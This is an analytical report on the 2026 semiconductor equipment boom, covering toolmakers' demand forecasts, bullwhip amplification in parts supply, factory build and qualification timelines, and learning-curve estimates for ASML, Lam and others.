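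### How long will the 2026 boom last?

Toolmakers' managers say they can see demand further ahead than usual. Some of ASML's customers want to order for 2029 and 2030, though Khaleej Times reports that ASML is not yet accepting those orders. Chipmakers are signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which lets them give ASML forecasts several years out. Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales* reports that Applied's largest customers now give it rolling eight-quarter forecasts.

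Applied expects spending on wafer fab equipment to rise by more than 30% in 2027, so it plans to double its output of systems by 2028 from the level of late 2026, according to Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Call Highlights AI Demand and 2027 Growth Outlook*. Doubling in two years would mean growth of about 41% a year. Lam's managers expect the market to exceed $200 billion in 2027 and say they can see demand through 2028. Lam hired about 1,900 people in one quarter.

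Many investors are less sure. ASML's shares traded at more than 45 times expected earnings in June 2026 and about 30 times in October, although analysts had raised their earnings estimates between those dates. Janardan Menon of the investment bank Jefferies attributed the lower valuation to doubts about "very high 2028 and 2029 expectations". He named the financing of AI projects and the shortage of power for data centres as the main risks. Other investors quoted in the same article expect supply to keep limiting ASML. In November, chip shares fell after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, although toolmakers were still reporting record results.

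Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said in December that he had seen no meaningful change in what customers were asking for, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Sees Advanced Packaging Growth Above 70%*. His finance chief, however, did not expect Lam's estimate of the 2027 market to keep rising as the 2026 estimate had, because chipmakers had already filled the spare space in their fabs and brought forward what they could.

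The managers' confidence isn't strong evidence, even though they are closer to the customers. They were just as confident in 2018, and ASML both overestimated and underestimated the market between July 2024 and July 2025. Share prices are a poor guide too, as 2022 showed. The managers' plans are better evidence than their forecasts, because a company that doubles output loses money if the forecast is wrong.

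In the third quarter of 2026, Lam spent $258 million on capital projects and about $1.3 billion on dividends and share buybacks. Lam may doubt the boom, or it may be short of things it can't buy quickly. Archer said some suppliers faced demand that was growing faster than Lam's own business.

Chipmakers also hesitate to expand, so toolmakers never see the full demand for AI chips. Elon Musk complained in 2026 that the maximum rate at which Samsung, TSMC and Micron are "comfortable expanding" is much lower than he would like.

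### Would a takeoff end the hesitation?

A takeoff would raise both the chance that a new slot is used and the profit it earns, so by the rule above toolmakers should build more. But even a toolmaker that was certain of a takeoff would have to consider how long the fast growth would last. Suppose fabs double their capacity from 100 to 200 in one year, replacing 5% of their tools as before, and then slow to 20% growth. They buy 105 units of tools in the first year and 50 in the second. A toolmaker that had built enough slots to meet the first year's demand would have about half of them empty in the second, even though the chip industry was still growing at what used to be a boom rate.

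The toolmaker in the example can tolerate this because it needs less than two busy years out of ten. The supplier needs more than five, so a three-year surge would justify the toolmaker's slot but not the supplier's. Higher prices could change this if enough of the extra profit reached the supplier. If the supplier earned 10 instead of 2 on a used slot, its threshold would fall from 1 in 2 to 1 in 6. Contracts that make customers pay for idle capacity would have a similar effect.

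Toolmakers would also have to recognise the takeoff, and most of what they can observe would look the same in a bubble. In both cases, order books fill up and fabs run at full capacity, as Lam says they do now. Deposits discourage customers from ordering more than they need, and ASML's finance chief calls its deposits "enough to hurt" a customer who cancels. But a chipmaker that sincerely overestimates demand will still pay the deposit.

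The companies that use the chips have better evidence of whether demand reflects a takeoff or a bubble. In a takeoff, each chip does more useful work as the AI improves, so the rent on older AI chips should hold up even as many new ones are installed, whereas in a bubble it should fall. It also matters whether AI companies pay for chips out of revenue or with borrowed money, because borrowers may have to stop ordering when interest rates rise. A growing stock of chips waiting for electricity would be a bad sign for toolmakers in either case.

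Even these signs only show demand today, and a slot started now opens later. But a toolmaker with a threshold of 1 in 6 should start building while it still thinks a bubble is much more likely than lasting demand. Its supplier, with a threshold of 1 in 2, has to think demand will probably last.

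## How does a demand surge travel through the parts suppliers?

A surge in demand reaches parts suppliers late and amplified. A toolmaker whose sales rise by 10% may order 20% more parts for a while, because it also needs more parts in its production pipeline and wants spare stock in case of shortages. Its suppliers can't tell how much of the increase will last, and experience has taught them to doubt it. If that makes them slow to expand, a shortage of valves can delay a machine worth many millions.

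### Who makes the parts

| Part | Examples of makers | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Optics for ASML's scanners | Zeiss | One |
| Laser that drives the EUV light source | Trumpf | One |
| DUV light sources | Cymer (an ASML subsidiary), Gigaphoton | Two |
| Vacuum valves | VAT | One dominant firm, several small ones |
| Radio-frequency power supplies | Advanced Energy, MKS, Daihen | A few |
| Gas-delivery units | Ultra Clean, Ichor | Several |
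| Ceramic parts and wafer chucks | Kyocera, NGK Insulators, CoorsTek | Several, but each part fits one tool |
| Motion stages and wafer handlers | Toolmakers themselves, contract makers such as VDL | A few |
| Ordinary electronics | Hundreds of firms | Many |

Sometimes the parts that run short are ones with several suppliers. Zeiss plans its output together with ASML, which buys most of what its chip-optics business makes. Makers of circuit boards and connectors have no such tie to toolmakers, which buy far less from them than carmakers and phone makers do. In a general shortage, toolmakers may have to wait behind those larger customers.

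These suppliers have suppliers too. A firm that assembles gas-delivery units buys flow controllers, valves and steel fittings, and it may need more metal-cutting machines to expand. Those machines come from another industry with its own backlog of orders.

### How orders grow on the way down

In the 1990s, managers at Procter & Gamble noticed that babies used nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied widely and the company's own orders for materials varied even more. They called this the bullwhip effect, according to *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997).

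A demand surge reaches parts suppliers mainly through toolmakers' forecasts. Suppose a toolmaker uses 100 vacuum valves a quarter and the valve maker takes four quarters to deliver. The toolmaker needs 400 valves on order or in stock. If it starts using 110 a quarter and expects that to last, it needs 440. It orders 110 to replace what it used and 40 to fill the pipeline, so a 10% rise in use becomes a 50% rise in orders. If use stays at 110, orders fall to 110 the next quarter.

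A more cautious toolmaker would average its valve use over several quarters before changing its forecast. If it averaged over eight quarters, it would order 115 valves a quarter for two years, then 110.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, turned this into a formula. Let L be the lead time and p the number of periods in the average. Each period the buyer orders

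(1 + L/p) × the latest demand − (L/p) × the demand p periods before that.

If demand varies at random around a steady level, the variances of the two terms add up:

variance of orders / variance of demand = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

If a buyer faces a lead time of four quarters and forecasts demand from an eight-quarter average, the variance of its orders is at least 2.5 times the variance of demand. With a lead time of eight quarters, it is at least 5 times, which makes the typical swing in orders at least about 2.2 times as large as the swing in demand. A buyer that also adjusts its safety stock will amplify the swings further.

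*The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same researchers, extends the result to longer chains. If each company sees only its direct customer's orders, the variance ratios multiply. Three layers with a ratio of 2.5 each give a combined ratio of at least 15.6, which means swings about four times as large as those in the original demand.

The formula describes random fluctuations in demand. In a boom, demand has moved to a higher level, so the pipeline has to grow and the extra orders are not a mistake. Demand for tools also tends to resemble the previous quarter's, and with a correlation of 0.9 from one quarter to the next, the amplification factor falls from 2.5 to about 1.9. But in a takeoff every buyer would be forecasting a trend, and Chen and colleagues show that buyers who do this amplify swings in demand more than buyers who assume a steady level, even if there is no trend.

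Lead times also lengthen in a boom, which makes toolmakers order more parts and lengthens lead times further. Suppose the valve maker now quotes a lead time of eight quarters instead of four. A toolmaker using 110 valves a quarter then needs 880 on order rather than 440, so it orders an extra year's worth even though it is using valves at the same rate.

Ordering in batches adds to the swings. A toolmaker that uses 10 fittings a week may order 130 once a quarter, so the supplier gets one large order followed by twelve weeks with none. Expected price increases have a similar effect, because buyers order early to avoid them.

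Rationing is the most damaging cause of inflated orders in a shortage. Say three toolmakers each need 50 power supplies and the supplier can make 100. If it shares them out in proportion to orders, each toolmaker gets 33. If one ordered 100 while the others ordered 50, it would get the 50 it needs. So all three order 100, each still gets 33, and the supplier has orders for 300 when the real need is 150. If the supplier builds capacity for 300, half will stand idle.

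In double ordering, a buyer orders the full quantity from two suppliers and cancels with the slower one. This works for connectors and circuit boards but not for Zeiss mirrors, which have no second supplier. A buyer can still ask Zeiss for more mirrors than it needs.

Lee and his co-authors stress that all four causes come from rational behaviour. Each buyer does what makes sense given how its suppliers forecast and ration, so asking managers to be more sensible won't remove the effect.

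### What happened to real orders

The best data on this in chipmaking equipment come from around 2000, when researchers got access to the order records of very large chipmakers. They studied orders from chipmakers to toolmakers, one level above the parts suppliers, but a parts supplier that receives a forecast (a "soft order") must also decide whether to start work before the customer commits.

*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) followed 143 soft orders from one chipmaker to one large toolmaker. The chipmaker could cancel or reschedule for free. It cancelled 43 of the orders and changed the delivery date of 76 of the other 100. It wanted delivery within about three months of a firm order, but the toolmaker needed 4.5 months on average, so the toolmaker had to start work before the order was firm to deliver on time.

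The researchers then worked out what costs would make the toolmaker's actual starting times the best choice. The toolmaker behaved as if holding a finished machine cost three times as much as delivering late, and a cancellation cost twice as much as delivering late. For the chipmaker, lateness was the larger cost, because a late tool can idle part of a fab. The method assumes that the toolmaker was optimising, so the ratios are inferred from its behaviour and may not match the costs in its accounts.

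A second study by the same team, *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005), covers far more suppliers. It uses 3,031 orders that one chipmaker placed with 78 equipment suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm. Not all the rest were padding, since the period includes the crash of 2001, when a chipmaker would have cancelled orders it had meant to place.

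Suppliers took the chipmaker's past behavior into account. Each month by which the chipmaker shifted an order's delivery date added about a quarter of a month to the expected lead time. Suppliers that had seen more cancellations delivered later, and the estimated effect was almost six times as strong in an upturn, when they had other customers to serve. The chipmaker in turn cancelled more orders with suppliers that had been late. Terwiesch and colleagues report that a week's lateness raised the chance of cancellation by 19 percentage points, but they seem to have misread their model. Its coefficient of 0.19 implies about 5 points when roughly half of all orders are cancelled. Either way, padding orders slows deliveries, which leads to more padding.

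Orders for machine tools, the machines that cut and form metal, can change by more than 50% in a year, while GDP moves by 2 or 3%. In *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain* (1995, final version 2000), Anderson, Fine and colleagues simulated a manufacturer and the company that builds its machine tools. At its peak, the inventory effect, which is the bullwhip proper, was only about a quarter as large as the accelerator effect. However, the model left out cancellations, so it could not capture double ordering.

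In their simulation, a lasting rise of just 8% in demand for the manufacturer's product made the machine builder's backlog grow for about 20 months. New workers were half as productive as trained ones and took up trained workers' time. Under strong cycles, the builder needed 18% more staff for the same average capacity, because it kept laying off experienced people and hiring beginners. A parts supplier that machines vacuum chambers or polishes ceramics probably faces a similar problem.

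### The shortages of 2021 and 2022

During the pandemic boom, toolmakers had plenty of orders but lacked parts, often chips. Applied Materials blamed parts shortages when its sales for the quarter ending in October 2021 were about 3% below the midpoint of its forecast. Lam fell about 4% short in each of the next two quarters. In April 2022, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told investors that a large industrial company had been buying washing machines to take the chips out of them.

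One late part can hold up a whole tool because a toolmaker needs every part at once. If each of ASML's roughly 900 product suppliers were on time for 99.9% of machines, independently of the others, all 900 would be on time for only about 41% of machines. Reaching 91% would require each supplier to be on time for 99.99% of machines. In a surge, suppliers' delays happen at the same time because many suppliers are short of the same chips, metals or workers.

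A machine waiting for a part also takes up factory space. If a factory has room for 30 tools and each one takes seven months instead of six because of the wait, output falls from 60 tools a year to 51, even with the same floor space and staff. Lam got around this by shipping some machines incomplete and adding the missing parts in the customer's fab. By mid-2022 it had more than $2 billion of deferred revenue, part of it for such machines.

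Losing a single supplier has about the same effect as a general shortage. In February 2023 a ransomware attack halted production at MKS, which makes power supplies and flow controllers. Applied Materials expected the attack to reduce its sales by about $250 million, or roughly 4%, in one quarter.

These misses are small next to the 44% growth in industry billings in 2021. Parts shortages did more damage than the misses show, because the forecasts already allowed for the shortages that managers knew about. Still, the shortages slowed a very fast expansion that year without coming close to stopping it.

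What came next was harder on the suppliers. The companies' accounts show the following sales.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chipmaking equipment (billings) | $102.6bn | $107.6bn | $106.3bn | −1% |
| VAT (vacuum valves) | CHF 0.90bn | CHF 1.15bn | CHF 0.89bn | −23% |
| Ultra Clean (gas delivery) | $2.10bn | $2.37bn | $1.73bn | −27% |
| Ichor (gas delivery) | $1.10bn | $1.28bn | $0.81bn | −37% |

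Ultra Clean and Ichor sell mostly to Lam and Applied. Lam's sales fell by about a quarter in 2023 but Applied's held up, so Ichor's 37% drop is too large to be explained by its customers' sales alone. Toolmakers were also using up the parts they had stockpiled, as the bullwhip effect predicts. Managers who remember the 2023 drop may be reluctant to double Ichor's capacity in the next boom.

### Are parts the limit in 2026?

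ASML says its suppliers are not limiting its growth, according to Khaleej Times, but they have had to support only the growth ASML asked of them.

ASML's finance chief, Dassen, was more careful in July. According to Webull's transcript, he described the plan for about 85 EUV machines in 2027 as a balance between what customers wanted and what ASML was asking of itself and its supply chain. If customers needed considerably more, he said, ASML would have to look at the supply chain again. He also said the 30% increase in EUV machines would add about 45% more wafer capacity, because the newer machines are faster. Suppliers therefore don't need to make 45% more mirrors or valves to provide that capacity.

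Immersion scanners are a better test of how suppliers cope with a reversal. In autumn 2025 ASML planned to ship "quite a few less" of them in 2026 than the roughly 130 it now expects, Fouquet said in *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). ASML had to work with its suppliers to speed up output again, and they managed it within the year. But 130 only matches the 2025 level, so this shows that suppliers can recover quickly but is little evidence of whether they can grow.

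Lam has described more strain, with demand on some of its suppliers growing faster than its own business. It buys from many of the same firms as Applied, which is also expanding fast. The AI boom also directly raises demand for some of these suppliers' products. Advanced Energy, for example, makes power supplies for both data centres and etchers, so a takeoff would increase demand for both.

ASML and Lam may both be right, because ASML relies on partners such as Zeiss that follow its plans years in advance, while Lam's suppliers serve several fast-growing customers at once. When growth is 30% a year, parts supply seems to cause problems for some toolmakers but to be manageable for ASML.

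### Do the usual remedies work?

Sharing forecasts reduces the amplification, but much of it remains even when all the companies have the same data and use the same methods, because they still have to cover their lead times. In the three-layer chain above, with each lead time at four quarters, the variance ratio is at least 15.6 if companies see only their direct customers' orders. If all three see the original demand, Chen and colleagues' formula gives 8.5.

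Suppliers also have to believe the forecasts they are given. In the 1990s Boeing fell behind on its 747s partly because its suppliers distrusted its forecast of strong growth. Cohen and colleagues note that a year later, after the Asian financial crisis, the suppliers' caution looked wise. The chipmaker in Terwiesch's study responded to the findings by forecasting ranges ("between 5 and 10 tools") instead of single numbers, which at least shows suppliers how uncertain the forecast is.

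A forecast is more credible when the chipmaker making it has money at stake. Cohen and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if the chipmaker shared the toolmaker's costs. Deliveries were about 0.35 months late on average. In the model, halving both the toolmaker's holding cost and its cancellation cost cut the delay by 0.15 months, and doubling the penalty for lateness had about the same effect. No single change eliminated the delay. ASML's customers now pay deposits, which similarly make it costly to cancel. The deposits protect ASML, but its suppliers benefit only if ASML places firm orders with them.

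Buffer stock works well for cheap, common parts and badly for expensive, specific ones. ASML will stop building one of its EUV models around the end of 2026 because the Zeiss optics made for it will have run out. The next model uses different optics, so a large stock of the old ones would have been worth little. Building up a buffer also creates a demand surge. A toolmaker that uses 100 valves a quarter and wants an extra quarter's stock within a year has to order 125 a quarter, then drop back to 100.

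In a takeoff, a stockpile of parts would mostly delay a shortage. Suppose a toolmaker holds half a year's worth of a part, its need for that part doubles every year, and the supplier can raise output by only 30% a year. The stock would run out after about 15 months.

A second supplier is the most complete protection against a fire or a cyberattack at the first, and having one is standard practice for ordinary electronics. It is least available for the parts where it would matter most, such as ASML's optics, which Zeiss has spent decades on and a rival would need years to match. A second supplier is easier to develop for valves, power supplies and ceramics, but splitting the volume gives each supplier less reason to build a new factory. A toolmaker also can't switch suppliers as soon as the first runs late. Chipmakers insist that each new tool be identical to those already in the fab, so even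 a small change of part has to pass tests first.

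## How long does it take to build and qualify a new toolmaking factory?

The fastest recent toolmaking factory shipped its first modules about 18 months after the company announced it. The slowest is scheduled to take about five years. After its first shipments, a factory seems to need about another year to reach its full rate. These times depend little on the size of the building and more on whether the land was ready and how precise the product is.

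### Recent projects

| Project | Announced | Construction began | Early plan | Outcome or latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research, Penang (Malaysia) | Feb 2020 | May 2020 | First shipment mid-2021 | Opened Aug 2021, first modules already shipped |
| Tokyo Electron, Tohoku (Japan) | – | Mar 2024 | Building complete autumn 2025 | Complete late 2025, operation due Apr 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron, Miyagi (Japan) | Feb 2025 | June 2025 | Building complete summer 2027 | Not yet due |
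| Zeiss, Wetzlar (Germany) | Oct 2022 | Mar 2023 | Complete in 2025 | Still under construction in July 2026 |
| Zeiss, Oberkochen (Germany) | – | May 2022 | – | First offices occupied July 2026, other buildings to follow |
| Applied Materials, Singapore | – | – | – | Opened June 2026 |
| ASML, Eindhoven (Netherlands) | Apr 2024 | Sept 2026 | First 5,000 staff by early 2028 | First phase due in 2029 |

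A factory's opening date is only a rough guide to when production starts. Applied's $500 million Singapore campus was already in volume production when it opened, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials opens $500 million manufacturing campus in Singapore* (2026), but the first building Zeiss occupied at Oberkochen was an office block.

### Land and permits

Lam started building in Penang three months after it announced the project, its regional head told Ng (2020) in *Spotlight on Lam Research Expanding Global Capacity*. It had picked a plot in an existing industrial park. Tokyo Electron broke ground in Miyagi four months after its announcement, next to a development building it already had. Both companies must have done some planning before their announcements, so preparation took longer than three or four months.

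ASML needed 29 months to get from a letter of intent to a building site for its new campus, on about 35 hectares of undeveloped land near Eindhoven Airport. The letter dates from April 2024 (Briefly, *ASML to build large new campus in Eindhoven*). The city bought part of the land in January 2025 (Techzine, *ASML to build large new campus in Eindhoven*, 2026). In March 2026 the city council changed the zoning plan and the province granted an exceptional permit for nitrogen emissions, which Dutch law restricts near nature reserves (Roos, *ASML's BIC expansion gets the final green light*, 2026). The city also had to publish a notice that it meant to lease ASML about 31 hectares, because it was not holding an open competition for the land (Gemeente Eindhoven, 2026).

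Governments control most of these steps, and ASML could do little except pressure officials. In 2024 it threatened to build abroad unless they issued permits, improved roads and guaranteed electrical connections, according to Sterling's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion*.

ASML first expected to open the campus "around or after 2030", then moved the date up to 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML accelerates 50-football-fields-size mega expansion plans in the Netherlands*. When construction began, ASML (2026) gave 2029 for a first phase with room for at least 3,000 employees. These dates may refer to slightly different milestones, since staff can move into one building before a whole phase is finished.

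### From shell to full rate

Lam's Malaysian factory had a roof ten months after construction began, according to Malaysia's investment agency (MIDA, *Lam Research to start operations at RM1b Malaysian facility*, 2021). Zeiss took 15 months to reach the same stage at Wetzlar, although that factory is several times smaller (ZEISS, 2024). Zeiss makes lithography optics there and measures them to the nanometre, so it needs a building that doesn't vibrate.

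Cleanrooms, assembly bays and test bays come next. A test bay needs the same power, cooling, vacuum and process gases that a fab would supply, because the toolmaker has to run the tool before it ships. Lam opened its factory five months after the roof went on. Tokyo Electron planned to start operating at Tohoku four months after the building was complete, according to estie, a Japanese property-data company. Zeiss was still building at Wetzlar more than two years after it finished the shell.

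Tokyo Electron, like Zeiss, appears to have run late. SemiMedia reported that the company would finish a new development building at its Kyushu subsidiary in autumn 2024, but AEI's *Tokyo Electron Completes New IC Tool Development Line* describes what seems to be the same building, completed in October 2025. These delays may not show how long construction has to take, because orders for some tools were weak in 2024 and a company with spare capacity has little reason to pay for construction overtime.

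A toolmaker can order the equipment for its new line while the building's shell is under construction. The equipment includes jigs, which hold heavy modules in exact position while technicians join them, and instruments that check the result. Most of it would plausibly take six to twelve months to arrive, though toolmakers rarely publish figures. Optics are harder because the instrument that measures a mirror has to be more accurate than the mirror.

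A company can also hire and train people during construction if it has somewhere to train them. Lam used a temporary site in Penang while its factory went up. It first planned to hire 350 people by the end of 2021, then raised the figure to more than 600, according to MIDA's *Lam Research strengthens global manufacturing network with largest manufacturing facility in Malaysia* (2021). Zeiss's chip-optics staff at Wetzlar grew from 170 in 2017 to about 380 in early 2023, or roughly 15% a year (ZEISS, 2023). ASML avoids much of this hiring and training in Eindhoven because most of the first 3,000 people will move there from its other sites. But those people already build machines or support those who do, so the campus will add less output than it would with the same number of new hires.

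The last stage is ramping up to full production. In 2022, the year after Lam's Penang factory opened, the company's chief executive said it was not yet fully ramped up, according to SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research Is Outsourcing More Than 1/3 Of Their Manufacturing To Malaysia*. In Miyagi, Tokyo Electron expects to finish its building in summer 2027 and reach 1.8 times its earlier capacity by 2028, according to DIGITIMES's *Tokyo Electron to triple output with US$728 million smart fab* (2025). That schedule leaves six to 18 months for the ramp-up.

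### Why a tool from a new line has to be proved again

Engineers tune each step of chipmaking to suit the others. If a new etcher cuts slightly deeper at the edge of the wafer than the old ones, the fault may not show up until someone tests the finished chips. Chipmakers therefore insist on identical tools, a policy Intel called "Copy Exactly". According to Asia Business Daily's *Tokyo Electron Korea Holds Groundbreaking Ceremony for Yongin Office*, even minor changes can lower the yield, the share of chips that work, so Tokyo Electron is building a centre in South Korea that reproduces its customers' production conditions.

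Tools built at a second factory can differ from the originals even if the design is the same, because the technicians are new, the jigs differ slightly, and some parts may come from a local supplier. Qualification is meant to catch any effects of these differences.

The toolmaker first measures sample parts from the new supplier, installs them in a test tool and runs wafers through it. Then it builds a few tools on the new line and compares them with tools from the old one. Before shipping, it checks each tool for leaks, moves wafers through it many times, and processes test wafers to count stray particles and measure how evenly the tool treats the surface. For a scanner, the key test is overlay, or how accurately each printed layer lines up with the one beneath it.

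The toolmaker then takes a large tool apart for transport, and its engineers rebuild it in the fab and repeat most of the tests. After that, the chipmaker typically splits a batch of real wafers between the new tool and an old one. It processes both halves identically from then on and compares the finished chips.

That comparison is the slow part. A wafer can take up to six months to get through a fab, so it may take that long to see how a tool used near the beginning affected the finished chips. A standard ageing test then runs the chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. With a few weeks of the toolmaker's own tests, fully proving a tool can take about eight months. A fab can get results sooner by running only the few steps around the new tool, but this shorter test may miss effects that appear later.

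Reliability takes time to prove as well. Suppose a chipmaker wants to be 90% confident that a tool runs for at least 500 hours between failures. If failures happen at random, a tool that averages T hours between failures has an e^(−t/T) chance of running for t hours without one. That chance drops to 10% when t is 2.3 × T, so the tool has to run for 1,150 hours, or 48 days, without failing. Four tools running at once could accumulate those hours in 12 days. Testing more tools doesn't reveal slow wear, though, because a seal that lasts five months will pass any shorter test.

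Once a toolmaking line is qualified, later tools need only routine acceptance tests. A customer that urgently needs the tool can shorten the initial qualification by making chips for sale on it before all the test results are in, at the risk of losing those wafers if the tool is faulty.

A new kind of tool takes far longer, because engineers still have to find out how to make it work. ASML shipped its first high-NA machine to Intel in December 2023. By July 2026, Intel was using high-NA tools to make some of its processors, but Fouquet said that ASML was still working to make them as mature as its standard machines. Jacob reports that Samsung plans to start mass production with them by 2028 and TSMC by 2030. Toolmakers could avoid this delay if a takeoff only required more of today's tools.

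### More output without a new factory

All of ASML's planned growth to 2028 has to come from quicker routes, since the Eindhoven campus opens too late. To raise low-NA EUV output from about 65 machines a year to 110 with no extra floor space, ASML would have to cut its average cycle time by 41%, for example from six months to three and a half. Fouquet told analysts that ASML has "the space" and "the recipe" for this, according to Webull. ASML hasn't said how much of the gain depends on faster assembly and how much on rearranging the floor. Some of it should come from experience.

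Extra shifts are the simplest way to shorten the cycle. Two eight-hour shifts on weekdays cover 80 of the week's 168 hours. If four months of a six-month cycle are manual work and the rest is automatic testing, working around the clock would cut the four months to about two. A factory that shipped 60 tools a year could then ship 90, but it would need about twice as many trained crews.

Converting existing space can be much quicker than building. Zeiss added more than 3,000 square metres of production space at its old Wetzlar site in October 2023, a year after it announced the new factory there. That is a quarter of the new factory's production area, and it was ready at least 33 months before the new factory.

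A toolmaker can also have other companies build modules or supply workers. SemiMedia described a Tokyo Electron plant, apparently the one at Tohoku, that would raise equipment capacity by 50%. It would have 900 production workers, half of them from partner companies. Outsourcing a module frees floor space at the toolmaker, but the wait for parts gets longer if the partner can't keep up.

Moving final tests to the customer's site, as ASML already does for some customers, also frees assembly slots. If this shortens a six-month cycle to five months, the same floor can produce 20% more machines. ASML hasn't published how much output it has gained.

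ASML is also counting on upgrades and faster models until the campus opens, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

### The shortest possible schedule

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. The table gives its estimated length for two factories built without regard to cost, one making etchers and the other EUV scanners. The last two columns show only the months each step adds to the total.

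| Step | Usual time | Can overlap with | Etcher: months added | EUV: months added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 3 to 29 months | Design, ordering jigs | 1 | 1 |
| Shell, cleanroom and test bays | 15 to 40 months or more | Jigs, hiring | 10 | 18 |
| Jigs and measuring equipment | 6 to 12 months (estimate) | Construction | 0 | 0 |
| Hiring and training | 6 to 12 months (estimate) | Construction | 0 | 0 |
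| First tool from the new line | 2 to 6 months (estimate) | Qualification of parts | 2 | 6 |
| Proof in the customer's fab | up to about 8 months | Start of the ramp | 3 | 4 |
| Ramp to full rate | about a year | Later customer tests | 6 | 12 |
| Total | | | 22 | 41 |

These totals assume a plot that already has permits and a power connection, an unchanged tool design, experienced crews on loan from an older factory, suppliers that can deliver the parts, and customers who start production before every test is finished. The ten months for the etcher factory is a third less than Lam's 15. Builders would have to save that time by working around the clock and handing over the first bays before the rest is finished. The 18 months for EUV may be too optimistic, because it is slightly shorter than Tokyo Electron's construction time at Tohoku and much shorter than the 28 to 39 months that ASML has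 allowed for its own first phase.

For EUV, the assumption about parts is the weakest. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that only Oberkochen and Wetzlar can build the optical columns for ASML's scanners, and that ASML's annual report says Zeiss's capacity limits how many systems it can produce. ASML has since said that Zeiss isn't holding it back, and both statements can be true if Zeiss can support the present plan but not a much bigger one. If the bigger plan needed new optics buildings, the record at Oberkochen suggests that Zeiss's construction would set the overall timeline and could take more than four years. Jenoptik, a smaller optics supplier, planned to move faster, with operations at its Dresden plant expected to start in 2025, about three years after construction began (*Jenoptik breaks ground on €70M Dresden micro-optics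 facility*, 2022).

A company can start its next factory before the last one opens, so long building times don't cap growth by themselves, but they do determine how much new capacity must be under way at once. If capacity must grow at a yearly rate g and a factory takes L years to reach full rate, the new capacity under way must equal (1 + g)^L − 1 times the capacity already running.

| Growth per year | Etchers (22 months) | EUV scanners (41 months) |
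|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 100% | 2.6 times | 9.7 times |

To double EUV output every year by building new factories, ASML would need almost ten times its present capacity under construction at once. If it waited until a takeoff was obvious, new factories would add little for the first two years or more, and any extra scanners during that time would have to come from its existing factories.

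## How much faster do toolmakers build as they gain experience?

A toolmaker can usually build a machine faster after building it many times. In manufacturing generally, the work needed per unit has most often fallen by a little under a fifth each time cumulative output doubled. ASML is trying to cut the time it takes to build an EUV scanner by about 30%, which is probably more than experience alone would achieve. In a takeoff, building each tool faster would be one of the few ways to ship more tools before any new factory opens.

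### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described the pattern in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). Let T₁ be the time or cost of the first unit. The nth unit then takes

T₁ × n^(−b).

Every doubling of n multiplies the time by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright put it at about 20% for aircraft labour, so b is about 0.32. If the first aircraft took 100 days of work, the second would take 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.

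Dutton and Thomas (1984), in *Treating Progress Functions as a Managerial Opportunity*, collected 108 learning rates from studies of manufacturers. The most common was 18–19%, but they ranged from 45% down to −8%, meaning later units cost more than earlier ones. NASA has published rules of thumb for its cost estimators that give typical rates for each type of work.

| Type of work | Fall per doubling |
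|---|---|
| Complex machine tools, new models | 15–25% |
| Shipbuilding | 15–20% |
| Aerospace | 15% |
| Bought parts | 12–15% |
| Repetitive machining or electronics | 5–10% |

Toolmakers don't publish build times for individual machines, so how quickly they speed up has to be guessed from similar products. Complex machine tools are probably the closest match. *Firm Progress Ratios* (Hirsch, 1956) found that assembly hours at a machine-tool builder fell roughly twice as fast as machining hours. That should favour a company like ASML, which mostly assembles parts machined by others.

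These rates measure hours of work, but a toolmaker's output depends on how many weeks each tool occupies the factory floor. Those weeks fall as fast as the hours only if the crew stays the same size and waiting and testing times shrink at the same rate.

It is also hard to tell whether experience causes the improvement. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared several formulas on 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. Wright's law gave the best forecasts of cost, but a formula in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year did almost as well. Output of most of these technologies had grown exponentially, and when output grows at a steady rate, the two formulas predict the same cost curve.

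Learning from cumulative output (Wright's law) and learning over calendar time predict different build times when growth speeds up, as it would in a takeoff. Suppose a toolmaker's output has been growing by 30% a year and its build time has been falling by 8% a year, which is what a 20% learning rate implies. If output starts doubling every year, Wright's law predicts that build time will fall by 20% a year. But if the earlier gains depended on engineers having calendar time to find and fix problems, build time will keep falling by 8% a year. Both mechanisms are probably at work in toolmaking, so the estimates below, which use Wright's law, are somewhat optimistic for a very fast ramp.

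### ASML's shorter cycle

ASML's attempt to speed up EUV assembly is the clearest current case. In July 2026, its finance chief, Dassen, told reporters that the cycle time had been about 22 weeks a few quarters earlier and that ASML was now looking at 15 to 16 weeks, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

Little's law, a standard result about queues, converts this into output:

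output = tools in progress / cycle time.

A factory with 30 bays, each holding one machine, ships about 71 machines a year if each takes 22 weeks to build (30 × 52 / 22). Cutting build time by about 30%, to 15.5 weeks, raises output to about 101 machines a year, or 42% more, without adding bays. The percentage gain in output is larger than the percentage cut in time because output is inversely proportional to build time.

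ASML gets the 42% increase in output only if it starts 42% more machines a year, which requires 42% more parts. If it shortened the cycle but kept starting 65 machines a year, it would ship about 8 extra machines once, as the work in progress drained out, and then return to 65 a year with a third of the bays empty.

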